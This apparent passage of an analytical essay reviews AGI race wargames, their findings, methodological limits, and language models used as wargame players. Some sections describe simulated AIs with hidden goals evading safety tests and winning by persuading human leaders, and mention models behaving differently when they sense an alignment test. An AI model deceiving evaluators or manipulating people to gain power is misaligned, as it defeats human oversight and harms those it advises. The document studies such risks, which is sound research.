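A finish line in the rules presupposes that both countries are running towards it. Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", and it does leave readers free to choose the size of the prize and the danger. But it isn't neutral about whether there is a race, since AGI is certain to arrive and both countries value it equally. Abraham and colleagues list both assumptions among the model's limitations. They also note evidence that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models, while China may be more interested in spreading them through its economy. In Brookings' podcast, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman likewise discuss the two countries' differing strategies, under the title *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*

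Others accept that the countries could race but think the framing does harm. An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, rejects every step of the usual argument that the United States must win because whoever comes first will dominate. It argues that racing would be against both countries' interests even if they were level, and that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. In RAND's model, though, the two countries start with equal chances and still race if the prize is large enough and the danger small enough.

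Axios reports that people who think powerful AI can be safe also worry that seeing its development as a race will push companies into dangerous choices. The article presents Intelligence Rising as validating the alarm about runaway competition. The game is weaker support than it appears, because its briefing tells players they can win by developing transformative AI.

Defenders of the race framing can point out that many of those involved say they are racing. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership in AI, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) takes the race as given and argues that the United States has a security interest in making it safer, even if it never trusts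 China, shares its frontier models or slows its own development. A designer who agrees might fix the pace of AI and score players on how safely they get through the race. Sarah Kreps suggests, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, that a faster race might be more stable, which is another reason not to deduct points for speed alone.

The defenders have a good case for letting players race to AGI, but a much weaker one for making the race the only way to win. The statements from Brin and the White House are evidence of American ambitions, but CNAS found that AGI isn't yet Beijing's guiding goal. This suggests that a Chinese player should at least be able to succeed by other means.

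### Games that leave the question open

The Chinese player can draw a secret goal, such as building AGI first, spreading useful AI through the economy or avoiding American domination. The organiser can then see how often the American player races against a China that isn't racing. The American player's goal could vary too.

Adding countries might also help. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* warns that having only two states "perhaps presupposes conflict", and favors a small group of powers whose alliances shift. Players might then compete to supply AI to other countries, or ally against whichever country is ahead.

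Designers can also let play continue for two or three turns after someone builds AGI. The value of second place then depends on what happens in those turns, such as whether a follower catches up or the leader shares the benefits. The facilitator should choose the ending independently of AGI, so that a game in which nobody builds it still reaches a proper conclusion.

For players who want something to win, the rules could include a victory for everyone, as the US player in the online session suggested. For example, all teams could get 7 points if the world is stable and any AGI is safe, while a team that dominates the others would get 10. Teams could then succeed by cooperating, but they would still be tempted to try to dominate.

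Even without a score, the briefing can lead players to treat the game as a race. Two progress bars side by side will look like a race regardless of the rules. Organisers could leave out the word "race" and ask in the debrief whether players thought they were in one.

Organisers could also test how scoring affects play. Half of the groups would get a scorecard on which only first place counts, and the other half would get one that measures each country against its own goals. Everything else would stay the same. If groups with the first scorecard attacked each other much more often, organisers would know that the scoring caused at least some of the attacks.

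## What happened when the games were played

Records of the main games vary widely. RAND put notetakers in the room, while the facilitators of Intelligence Rising relied largely on memory. The most detailed accounts of the AI Futures exercise come from individual players.

| Game | Runs | Players per run | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12, but 20 to 60 at conferences | September 2020 to July 2024 | Recollections of three facilitators, with forms for 17 games |
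| Two Moonshots (Day After AGI) | 6 | 10 to 16 | Report from October 2025 | Notes from each session, which RAND analysts compared |
| AI Futures, cautious US and cautious China | 1 of each | Not stated | Not stated | One player's impressions of both |
| AI Futures, Adler's session | 1 | About a dozen | Account from June 2025 | Adler's own account |

Breakwater isn't in the table because RAND presents its results only as initial observations.

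### Intelligence Rising

Of the 43 games, 38 were for existing groups, including seven for think tanks or charities, seven for university courses and four for AI companies. The other five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

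After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form that told the story of the game and ranked 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats, by how prominent they had been. To prepare the 2025 paper, Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't run any of the games, gave the three facilitators the forms from their own sessions to refresh their memories. Each facilitator then listed recurring patterns separately, and the three sorted their lists into 12 groups together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore mostly report how often things happened in words instead of numbers:

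| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
| Teams made secret moves that contradicted their public statements | Most games |
| States raced through companies they supported | Most games |
| States raced each other directly | A large minority |
| The side that was behind attacked the leader | Quite a few games |
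| Teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI together | A few games |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety worries | Never |

**Companies usually start the race.** They recruit each other's researchers and favour projects that will increase their research capacity in later turns. They spend much of the negotiations telling both governments, including the rival one, how important AI safety is, but put most of their own capacity into making AI more capable. As they get close to the most advanced AI, they hurry to do the safety work they have skipped or try to get governments to pay for it.

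The last row of the table is striking because facilitators offered teams the option of delaying in almost every game, and many of the players worried about AI safety in real life. The rules may partly explain this result. In the earlier example with three systems that each have an 80% chance of being safe, the game ends well 51% of the time. If one team holds back, this rises only to 64%, and that team gives up its chance of winning with AI. A delay on the final turn also leaves no time to make the system safer. Real companies would have more time, but they might face a similar calculation if they expected their rivals to go ahead.

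Players who paused earlier did better. Pausing before anyone had AGI gave them time to check that the AI was safe, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say often prevented a catastrophe. They add that such caution may be less realistic.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or build the most advanced AI jointly, and in those that did, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated. The agreements with the best chance of success followed years of in-game trust-building and included strict verification. Even when nobody cheated, the ending typically still depended on a dice roll that determined whether the AI was safe.

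Governments were more successful at coordinating their own companies, especially in China. The Chinese team could nationalise its company fairly easily, while the US team more often partnered with one. In many of these partnerships, the government provided military protection, but the company kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI.

The US government and US companies often disagreed about autonomous weapons. The government wanted the companies to develop them because the companies had more AI researchers. Some companies refused, but in quite a few games companies agreed in return for government resources, and they often did the work in secret.

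**States that fell behind sometimes used force, even against a leader that had taken safety seriously.** They feared that the leader's AI would give it permanent dominance. In some games, a safe project failed because a rival started a war to keep the other side's values from shaping the future.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed or scattered researchers and wiped out safety work, while giving the surviving projects a reason to hurry. An attacker might gain time by delaying a rival, but both sides then had fewer resources for making their AI safe.

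When China blockaded Taiwan or seized its chip factories, American companies lost much of their supply of chips, which slowed AI development but did not stop it. The facilitators call Taiwan important but not decisive. Their games may have understated the damage because they were set up with new chip factories in Arizona opening in 2026 or 2027, and by the time of the paper the expected date had slipped to 2028.

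Cyber operations mattered more. Players could use them to steal a rival's work as well as delay it, and in a few games one side gained such a large lead in cyber power that the game ended before anyone had built the most advanced AI.

**Governments reacted late.** Players in government roles often worked on misinformation or data protection while companies were already automating large numbers of jobs or approaching the most advanced AI. Governments that took strong action on safety early sometimes turned to other matters in later turns. The game is designed so that passive governments fall behind, so it is more informative that players rarely prevented this, even though many of them knew the subject well.

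American elections added to the delay. The US team faces one every two turns, or four years. The facilitator considers factors such as unemployment and foreign interference, and then a dice roll decides the result. Before an election, the team sometimes used its actions only to help its party win, which could mean doing nothing about AI for two years.

The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted efforts to develop AI safely, because other countries could no longer rely on American agreements. In March 2025, shortly after such a change in real life, Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and added that AI safety could still be a priority under a government that treated it as part of national security.

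This finding calls for some caution because players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways, which the facilitators took as a sign of how uncertain the real effect would be. The facilitators also describe China as more predictable and responsible than the US, but the rules contribute to this contrast. The US team has to hold elections that can overturn its strategy, while the Chinese team keeps the same government throughout.

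### How the facilitators changed their minds

Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. Over those four years, all three became much more worried that a race could lead directly to war. They had seen that the side in second place could feel justified in attacking, because it had no assurance of keeping its independence once the leader had the most advanced AI.

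The facilitators also became more accepting of a possible Chinese victory. In the games, Chinese victories often came with serious safety work, and the facilitators came to think that losing a race to China would be far better than a global catastrophe, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy and values. They stress that they are strongly committed to Western values. But their change of mind depends on how mostly Western players portrayed China.

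The facilitators now think that good outcomes often require an agreement that whoever wins will leave the other side's political system alone. Such an agreement is hard to enforce. For example, China might promise that Western countries may still build their own advanced AI if it gets the most advanced AI first, but once it has that AI, they may have no way to hold it to its promise. The facilitators suggest building the limits into the AI systems, but both countries would then have to let outsiders inspect their most sensitive projects. The two sides could also disagree about what counts as autonomy, since a country might keep its government but have to rely on a foreign AI that censors what its citizens can ask.

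The facilitators became less certain about other things. They swung between optimism and pessimism about how a real race would end, and came to favour policies that would work across a wide range of events. They also concluded that giving companies and governments more information wouldn't change much unless their incentives changed too. Because the facilitators had designed the game, it's hard to tell how much these conclusions reflect the assumptions they built into it.

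Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe players who began with worries about privacy and biased algorithms, then moved on to catastrophic risks as the AI in the game advanced. Many became more willing to discuss the possibility that AI could transform society, but they were less willing to accept that a single company might become rich and powerful enough to control the future, though the facilitators point to the East India Company as a precedent.

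### RAND's Two Moonshots scenario

In October 2025, Predd and colleagues published their report on six runs of Two Moonshots. In the scenario, US officials first face a Chinese programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has reached AGI and wants government support.

RAND's notetakers recorded what players said they needed and what their discussions implied. After the sessions, analysts looked for the judgements that had shaped the players' advice. The report shows clearly why players disagreed but doesn't include how many held each view.

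Players disagreed about how to deal with China. Those who thought falling behind was the greater danger wanted to hold back China's AI progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about the AI itself preferred to seek an understanding with China.

Players who expected a lasting advantage for the first country to get AGI were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more likely.

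This stemmed from a disagreement about what AGI is. Smith and colleagues mention two common approaches. One defines AGI as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, and the other emphasises its ability to become superhuman quickly. Suppose the US government normally needs three months to agree on a response. A player who uses the first definition may think China would need years to turn AGI into military or economic power, so three months is acceptable. A player who uses the second may expect China to gain an insurmountable lead within two months, so three months is too long. The two players could therefore give the President opposite advice even if they both fully believed the same intelligence report.

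Players noticed this problem and wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and what that advantage would be. They debated specifically how a Chinese AGI would endanger American security, instead of assuming that it would.

Players also had to decide whether to believe the claims in the scenario. China's 12-month schedule might be unrealistic, and a company that asks for public money has a reason to call its latest model AGI. Players therefore wanted more government expertise on advanced AI at home and abroad, and an agreed way for officials and AI companies to work together before a crisis.

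In the second turn, an American company claims to have reached AGI first. If being first gives a lasting advantage, Beijing has reason to fear this announcement, much like the side that is behind in Intelligence Rising. Rushing ahead could then provoke the attack that supporters of that policy want to avoid. Two Moonshots has no Chinese player, so it can't test this.

Girven said the report was the first in a series, and that later reports would cover scenarios including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. In Robot Insurgency, advice about China depended on whom players blamed.

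### Two AI Futures sessions with opposite endings

One participant played two versions of the AI Futures exercise that differed mainly in which government was cautious. In the first, "Plan A", the US government was unusually competent and very worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government had those qualities, while the other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to. China couldn't secure a pause, and the AIs won easily.

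The participant explained that China had much less bargaining power. The United States had more compute and more international influence, and expected to win a race if talks failed. China couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose Washington.

A simple calculation shows why it matters which side is worried. Suppose control of the future is worth 100 points, and the United States is sure to beat China in a race. Let r be the probability, in Washington's view, that racing ends with AI taking over and both countries getting nothing. Racing is then worth 100(1 − r) points to the United States and nothing to China. If a pause removes the danger, the two countries can divide all 100 points. The United States will want at least as much as it expects from racing, so the most it will offer China is

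100 − 100(1 − r) = 100r.

If the United States thinks the risk is 30%, it can offer China up to 30 points, and China should accept almost any share because it would otherwise get nothing. If the United States sees no risk, it has no reason to offer anything. China's own estimate of the risk doesn't appear in the formula, so a worried China can't get a deal from an unworried United States by being more careful.

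China could improve its position by making an American victory less certain. If it reduced the US chance of winning to 80%, racing would be worth only 80 points to Washington even with no risk from AI, which would leave 20 points to bargain over. In the session, China could not close the compute gap in the nine months available, even if it put everything into trying. The organiser who thought China had been too timid wanted to try again, with China pushing harder for an early deal.

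The AIs in the second session won largely through persuasion. Once their advice was good enough, everyone with power needed an AI adviser to keep up with rivals who had one. The AIs, which were very persuasive but not yet superhuman, could then use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals.

Even AIs that followed their developers' rules posed a danger, because people who had taken an AI's advice could rewrite the rules to match its values. The AI could then pursue its own aims without breaking any rules. One participant concluded that training AIs to avoid undue influence over their users might be important.

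The leading developer's AIs made up about 20% of all AIs at the start, and just over half at one point. AIs with different instructions often came into conflict, but those available to the public had little effect on the result. The organisers thought these public AIs might have mattered more if there had been a pause.

Each version was played only once, with the AI's goals drawn separately, so the difference in endings could easily be luck. Even if humans had a 50% chance of winning each version, there would be a 25% chance that they would win the first and the AIs would win the second. The bargaining argument is more useful than the results because people can examine it without replaying the game.

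In June 2025, the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* published Adler's account of another session. The organisers had chosen about a dozen players who could influence the course of AI in their roles and had experience in fields such as AI and national security. A facilitator from the team behind *AI 2027* guided them, and the hope was that their choices would lead to a peaceful ending.

Adler played the AI and found this a useful way to see how a misaligned AI might try to succeed. According to the account's title, the simulation changed how Adler thinks about AI risk. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw similar changes in their players. This is evidence that playing can change someone's opinion, but not that the new opinion is correct.

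### What recurs under different rules

Some of these results turn up in games with very different rules, while others depend on a single design:

| Result | Intelligence Rising | Day After AGI | AI Futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments lack reliable information about AI | Common | Central to players' discussions | Safety tests miss an AI's hidden goals |
| Fear of a rival's lasting lead encourages aggressive choices | The side that is behind attacks | Some players recommend riskier measures | China's role includes this fear in one session |
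| Concern about AI leads people to seek cooperation with the rival | Sometimes, but agreements often fail | Some players recommend it | The US secures a pause in one session |
| A pause improves the ending | Often | No ending to observe | In one session |
| Several teams finish together | Often | Not possible | One AI is far ahead for part of one session |
| Elections disrupt US policy | Common | Not possible | Not reported |
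| The AI gains power by persuading people | No AI player | No AI player | In one session |

The lack of reliable information is probably the most widespread problem. It appears when players control the AI companies, when organisers write the companies' part, and when the players aren't American. In each session of the European exercises, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members after criminals had used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. The officials also depended on the developer for information. In the second turn, Shamir and colleagues introduced a competing model with the same abilities and few safety limits. It was "open-weight", meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the leverage it had over the first developer.

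The link between a first-mover advantage and aggression also appears in games with different formats. Players act on the fear of losing in Intelligence Rising and only give advice in Two Moonshots, but in both games risky measures become more attractive when players expect a lead to last. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the games had come from unrelated groups, because their designers read much of the same research and all chose scenarios in which getting AGI first might matter a great deal.

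The games seem to give conflicting evidence on whether a cautious China helps. In Intelligence Rising, the games China won were often the ones with the most safety work, but in the AI Futures exercise, China was cautious and still failed to prevent an AI takeover. This is probably because China was ahead in the first case and behind in the second. A country that leads can slow down and check its own AI, whereas one that trails has to persuade the leading country to do so. If this is right, the United States' attitude matters more than China's as long as the United States is ahead.

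Pauses worked in both games, though they came about differently. In Intelligence Rising, the players had to decide for themselves to seek one, and few groups reached an agreement. In the first AI Futures session, the organisers gave the United States a government that already wanted a pause. The session therefore suggests that a determined US government could get China to agree, but it doesn't show whether a US government would try.

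Other results are possible only under certain rules. An AI can't persuade a president unless someone plays or scripts the AI's part, and a game that covers one week is too short for an election to disrupt a strategy. The frequent ties in Intelligence Rising are also partly due to its long turns. In the AI Futures exercise, which has shorter turns, one AI was far ahead of the rest for part of a session.

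## How much a game's results can show

After a session in which China attacks an American AI company, an observer could conclude that such an attack could happen, that people like these players would choose it, or that it is likely. These claims need very different amounts of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It could happen | One session, and a check that every step would be possible outside the game |
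| Certain people would choose it | Many sessions with similar people, a record of their reasons, and comparison groups in a different situation |
| It is likely | All of the above, and good reason to think that the rules, the players and the starting position resemble reality |

A single session can show that something could happen. In one session, Alphabet openly began research towards AGI after the US team had used both of its actions, which showed how a treaty can fail because a government is busy elsewhere. Real governments aren't limited to two actions every two years, but their leaders also run out of time, so the mechanism seems realistic.

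To find out what people would choose, an organiser has to watch many groups, since any one group may include an unusually bold player. The organiser also needs a comparison. If 60% of groups attack when China is behind, we learn little about the effect of being behind unless we also know how many attack when the two countries are level.

The likelihood of an outcome is much harder to show with a game. The share of games that end in war depends on the players' choices, the numbers the designers chose and the dice. Nobody can check those numbers against a real race to AGI, so none of the AGI games can support a statement such as "there is a 30% chance of war".

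### Testing the 43 games

The study of 43 Intelligence Rising games is the broadest published account of an AGI game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of its weaknesses.

A game's rules can produce its findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game mechanic involved next to most of the patterns they report, so readers can consider which patterns might have appeared without it. American elections could hardly have disrupted policy without the election rule, but companies would probably still have poached each other's researchers, since real companies do. They list no mechanic for China's relatively responsible behaviour, which suggests that it came from the players and facilitators.

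It therefore matters who the players were. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who were experts in AI or training for the field, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this made the players' actions more realistic. That argument is fair for decisions inside an AI lab, but less so for decisions in Beijing or the White House. The players also tended to be young, educated and affluent. Their backgrounds affected how they played, with technically trained people often concentrating on capabilities and breakthroughs, and those from policy or business paying more attention to regulation and markets.

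Players also have little at stake, since starting a nuclear war in a game does them no harm. Online players were sometimes distracted by their email. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that wargames give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose decisions probably prevented nuclear war. If real danger makes people more careful, the games overstate the risk of war. But a real leader who expects to lose power might take risks that no player would, so it isn't clear whether the games overstate or understate that risk.

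Sponsors may have expectations too. Twenty-two of the games were paid workshops, and the first funding for the study came from the Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced AI. The facilitators received a fixed rate for paid games and often worked for free, so they had no direct financial reason to produce a frightening result. But one of the game's stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. A client who books such a workshop expects some danger and would find the game dull if little went wrong over the simulated decade.

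Forty-three runs is a lot for this kind of game, but how much they can show depends on the finding. Take the finding that no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI for safety reasons. If similar teams delayed with probability p, the chance of seeing no delays in 40 games would be

(1 − p)⁴⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 7%. Delays are therefore probably rare among such players under these rules. Events that happened in "a few games" are harder to pin down. Three cases in 43 games would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same three people ran all the games and shared lessons with each other.

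Finally, the facilitators reported most results from memory, which could distort the findings because people remember dramatic games better. Suppose 13 of the 43 games (30%) included an attack. If the facilitators clearly remember 12 of those but only 15 of the 30 peaceful games, attacks will seem to have happened in 12 of 27 games (44%). An analyst could partly check for this distortion by comparing the written forms from 17 of the games with what the facilitators said later, to see whether they remembered some themes as more prominent than they had been.

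As a precaution, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had a non-facilitator lead the exercise, collected each facilitator's answers separately, and left out games that used a major new rule from 2023. They acknowledge that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and would like other teams to run their own games and compare results. They say the game is mainly for teaching but can still help people explore plausible futures.

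This is a good defence of the claim that certain things could happen, but the paper sometimes goes further. It describes the theft of AI models or research secrets as one of the most likely triggers of all-out war late in an AI race. The games show how a theft could lead to war, but they can't show that theft is a more likely cause than, for example, a dispute over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI.

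### Can role-play predict real decisions?

There is some evidence that role-playing a conflict can help predict the decisions made in it. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green asked people to pick the most likely decision in real conflicts from a list. *Role Play Works* describes the first version of the study, from 2002. Some university students judged the conflicts unaided, game theory experts made forecasts, and other students acted out the conflicts as the opposing parties. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the research to eight conflicts, five of them from earlier work.

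| Method | Correct in the 2002 study | Correct across eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Students judging unaided | 27% | 32% (357 forecasts) |
| Game theorists | 28% | 31% (102 forecasts) |
| People acting out the conflict | 61% | 62% (105 forecasts) |

*Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) reports that the game theorists in the first study did no better than chance. Armstrong also thought that the design had favoured them, so role-play's real advantage might be even larger. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) found that having groups act out a conflict was more useful than the common advice to imagine oneself in the other side's position. Across nine conflicts, groups of novices who acted them out predicted 60% of the decisions.

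These results are impressive, particularly because the role-players weren't experts. But the three studies share researchers and some of the same conflicts, so they are not fully independent. The 105 role-play forecasts also cover only eight conflicts. If those eight happen to be easy to act out, more forecasts about them won't reveal that.

Applying the results to AGI is harder. In Green's studies, the researchers knew what had happened and could offer a short list of possible decisions. Nobody can write such a list for the first government to control an AGI. The role-players also acted out disputes between people, in a world that worked as they expected, whereas players in an AGI game have to accept the designers' guesses about what the technology can do.

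Long games add another difficulty because errors accumulate. If role-play predicts each decision correctly 62% of the time, the chance that it predicts five in a row correctly is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. For unaided judgement, which is right 32% of the time, the chance is only 0.3%. Role-play would still be much better, but a story that depends on five decisions would contain at least one error about 91% of the time.

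The evidence therefore best supports short games about a single decision, with people on both sides. The main AGI games each fit only part of this description. Intelligence Rising has players on both sides but covers a decade or more. Each Day After AGI session covers a short crisis, but nobody plays China, so it leaves out the interaction that Green's role-players acted out.

Organisers could test their games on events whose outcomes will be known soon. Before the next round of US–China talks on AI, for example, ten groups could act out the negotiations and seal their predictions, while ten others make a forecast without role-playing. If the role-players predicted more accurately over several rounds of talks, there would be more reason to take the organisers' AGI games seriously, although the method would still be untested on a new technology.

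### Turning a game into an experiment

A game can show how a rule affects players' decisions even if it doesn't predict the future. An organiser can change one rule, randomly assign groups to the old or new version, and compare what they do. Without random assignment, generals might play the new version and students the old one, and nobody could tell whether the rule or the players had caused a difference.

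*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) explains the thinking behind SIGNAL, an online game in which three players run fictional countries, two of them with nuclear weapons, and compete over five rounds for infrastructure, resources and territory. Fixed rules determine the result of every action, so the game needs no umpire. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that the online version records every move and message, including actions that players prepare and then withdraw. Those withdrawn actions could reveal a successful threat that a human notetaker would miss.

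The designers called the countries Orange, Green and Purple because even a superficial resemblance to real countries had changed how people played in early tests. This is a problem for games that name China and the United States, since players bring their own ideas about both. An organiser could run half of the sessions with the real names and half with invented ones to measure how much those ideas affect play.

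SIGNAL's first experiment tested whether players are more likely to use nuclear weapons when they have special types, such as low-yield bombs. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analysed 209 games without these weapons and 216 with them. Their figures imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of games in both groups. The special weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by an estimated 2% only. If the rate without them is taken as 73%, the data would fit a true rate with them of anywhere from about 64% to 81%.

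A fairly simple question could therefore remain open even after more than 400 games. When the researchers excluded the last round, in which players had no retaliation to fear, the estimated increase in the odds of nuclear use rose to 24%, though this could still have been chance. In a survey they gave about similar situations, the special weapons did make nuclear use significantly more likely. Survey respondents seem to have reacted differently from players, who had to play through the consequences.

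The designers deliberately made nuclear weapons cost about as much to use as other weapons and left it to players to punish their use. This makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it makes the overall rate of 73% nearly useless for estimating how often real crises turn nuclear.

Some RAND scholars objected that members of the public can't stand in for experts in geopolitics. Reddie said in *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* (Popular Science) that this might be right but that researchers can test it. In SIGNAL, players' education, expertise and occupation made little difference to how often games turned nuclear, though very few people have a president's experience.

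*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a US–China crisis game from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The 214 players, who had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, formed 48 teams. In the game, Chinese militia boats surround American warships near Taiwan, and each team advises the US president on whether to use a new AI-controlled defence system. The researchers randomly told teams that the system's accuracy was high or low and that its crew had a lot of training or little. In the second move, the system has accidentally killed Chinese militia members, and teams face a China that wants either to escalate or to keep things as they are.

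China's attitude changed the teams' choices, but the system's accuracy and its crew's training had no detectable effect. Only about 12 teams played each of the four combinations of accuracy and training, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect. As in the Day After AGI exercises, nobody played China.

### A test for an AGI game

The same approach could show whether poor intelligence about a rival makes an AGI race more dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a close precedent, a set of crisis games from early 2023 in which the organisers varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The organisers designed the games as a randomised trial, and the players each had at least ten years of experience in national security.

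For AGI, the simplest version would be a short game for two players, like Breakwater. It could work as follows:

1. Before anyone plays, the organisers publish their hypothesis and what they will count, such as the share of games in which either player attacks.
2. A survey asks players about their experience, their attitude to risk and how close they think each country is to AGI.
3. A coin toss assigns each pair to accurate intelligence, in which nine reports out of ten are correct, or poor intelligence, in which only six are.
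4. Everything else stays the same, including the two countries' hidden progress. Fixed rules decide the results, so an umpire can't treat the groups differently.
5. After the game, players say how close they thought the rival was and why they did or didn't attack.
6. The organisers publish the rules, moves and anonymous survey answers, including those from games in which nothing happened.

Designers also have to decide whether to tell players how reliable the reports are. Players who know that four reports in ten are wrong may ignore them, while players who don't know may attack because of a false alarm. Telling players tests how they handle poor intelligence, while not telling them tests the effects of misplaced trust in it. In the earlier calculation with two intelligence reports, a perfectly logical player never attacked on very poor intelligence. Real players might attack anyway because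 they can't stand the uncertainty.

The number of games needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. The table assumes that 30% of pairs attack with accurate intelligence, and that the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| Attacks with poor intelligence | Pairs in each group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 96 |
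| 50% | 93 | 372 |
| 40% | 356 | 1,424 |

Detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in how often an outcome occurs would take 186 games. With ten people per game, which is typical for Intelligence Rising, this would require 1,860 players and more than four times as many games as its facilitators ran in four years. Small games are therefore much better suited to experiments, although they leave out quarrels between companies and governments.

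RAND could also run an experiment with its Robot Insurgency scenario. Smith and colleagues have suggested letting future players identify the attacker quickly, and RAND could give that option to a random half of the groups. It would have to measure the effect with a vote or a written recommendation, since discussion notes are hard to count.

### What to record and publish

Better records would help even organisers who don't want to run an experiment. At a minimum, they should record the version of the rules, the players' backgrounds, every order, every dice roll and the reason for each important ruling. They should write down the result before the debrief, because players may start to reinterpret their choices as soon as they discuss them.

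The Hoover game shows how to publish a game's results without embarrassing anyone. Players signed consent forms. *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, the Hoover Institution's briefing for them, promised not to link comments or actions to individuals and said that the results would be made public. Lamparth and colleagues then released their data and code, except for details whose release would have violated players' privacy. The institution's archive has a permanent entry for the game, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas (2024), *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, so later researchers can find it.

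Organisers who work with governments may have to withhold more information. They could still publish the rules, the number of sessions and a list of outcomes. Without the number of sessions, a reader can't tell whether a dramatic event happened once in three games or once in 300.

### Language models as players

Some organisers may use language models as players because recruiting hundreds of people is expensive. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites an earlier study of models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma that collected nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. If these models played world leaders in a wargame, the outcome could therefore depend on which company's model the organiser chose.

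Lamparth and colleagues compared models directly with people by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the Hoover game. These models are now far out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The models seemed to do quite well. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

The differences between the simulated and human teams were more worrying. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to. Describing all six members of a team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did, though a human team made up of such people would presumably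 have acted differently.

Other early comparisons had different results. In a December 2023 game about Taiwan, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which the tendency to escalate varied widely between models and depended on which country a model was playing.

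Games played by newer models haven't settled the matter. Payne had three leading models play each other in simulated nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. League and Dawson then simulated their own crisis, in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. The models avoided war, and did so again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

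League and Dawson suggest that the goals in a game, rather than the models' character, might cause escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players had no set goals at first, and they could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered, and they call for larger, controlled experiments. If they are right about goals, goals might also cause escalation in AGI games with human players, who are often told to win a race.

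*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and mostly keep their doubts private. Models trained on this public record may well be too aggressive.

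A broader objection is that games between models produce data about models, whereas wargames are meant to study human judgement. Running more games doesn't solve this, because it samples the same model again rather than different leaders. If a model attacks in 60% of 10,000 runs, the margin of error is only about one percentage point, but it applies only to that model with that prompt. If human leaders would attack 20% of the time, the model's result is still 40 points too high as an estimate of what they would do.

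Unlike a leader, a model also has no career, allies or family at risk, and no memory of living through past crises. It may treat the whole situation as a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) is about this last problem.

Supporters can reply that student players also differ from real presidents, and that researchers can calibrate models against human games. Calibration is reasonable where human results exist. For example, an organiser could check whether a model reproduces the effect of accurate intelligence in 186 human games, then use it to explore levels of accuracy that no human game has tested. But each new model would need a new check, and a match in one scenario wouldn't guarantee a match in another.

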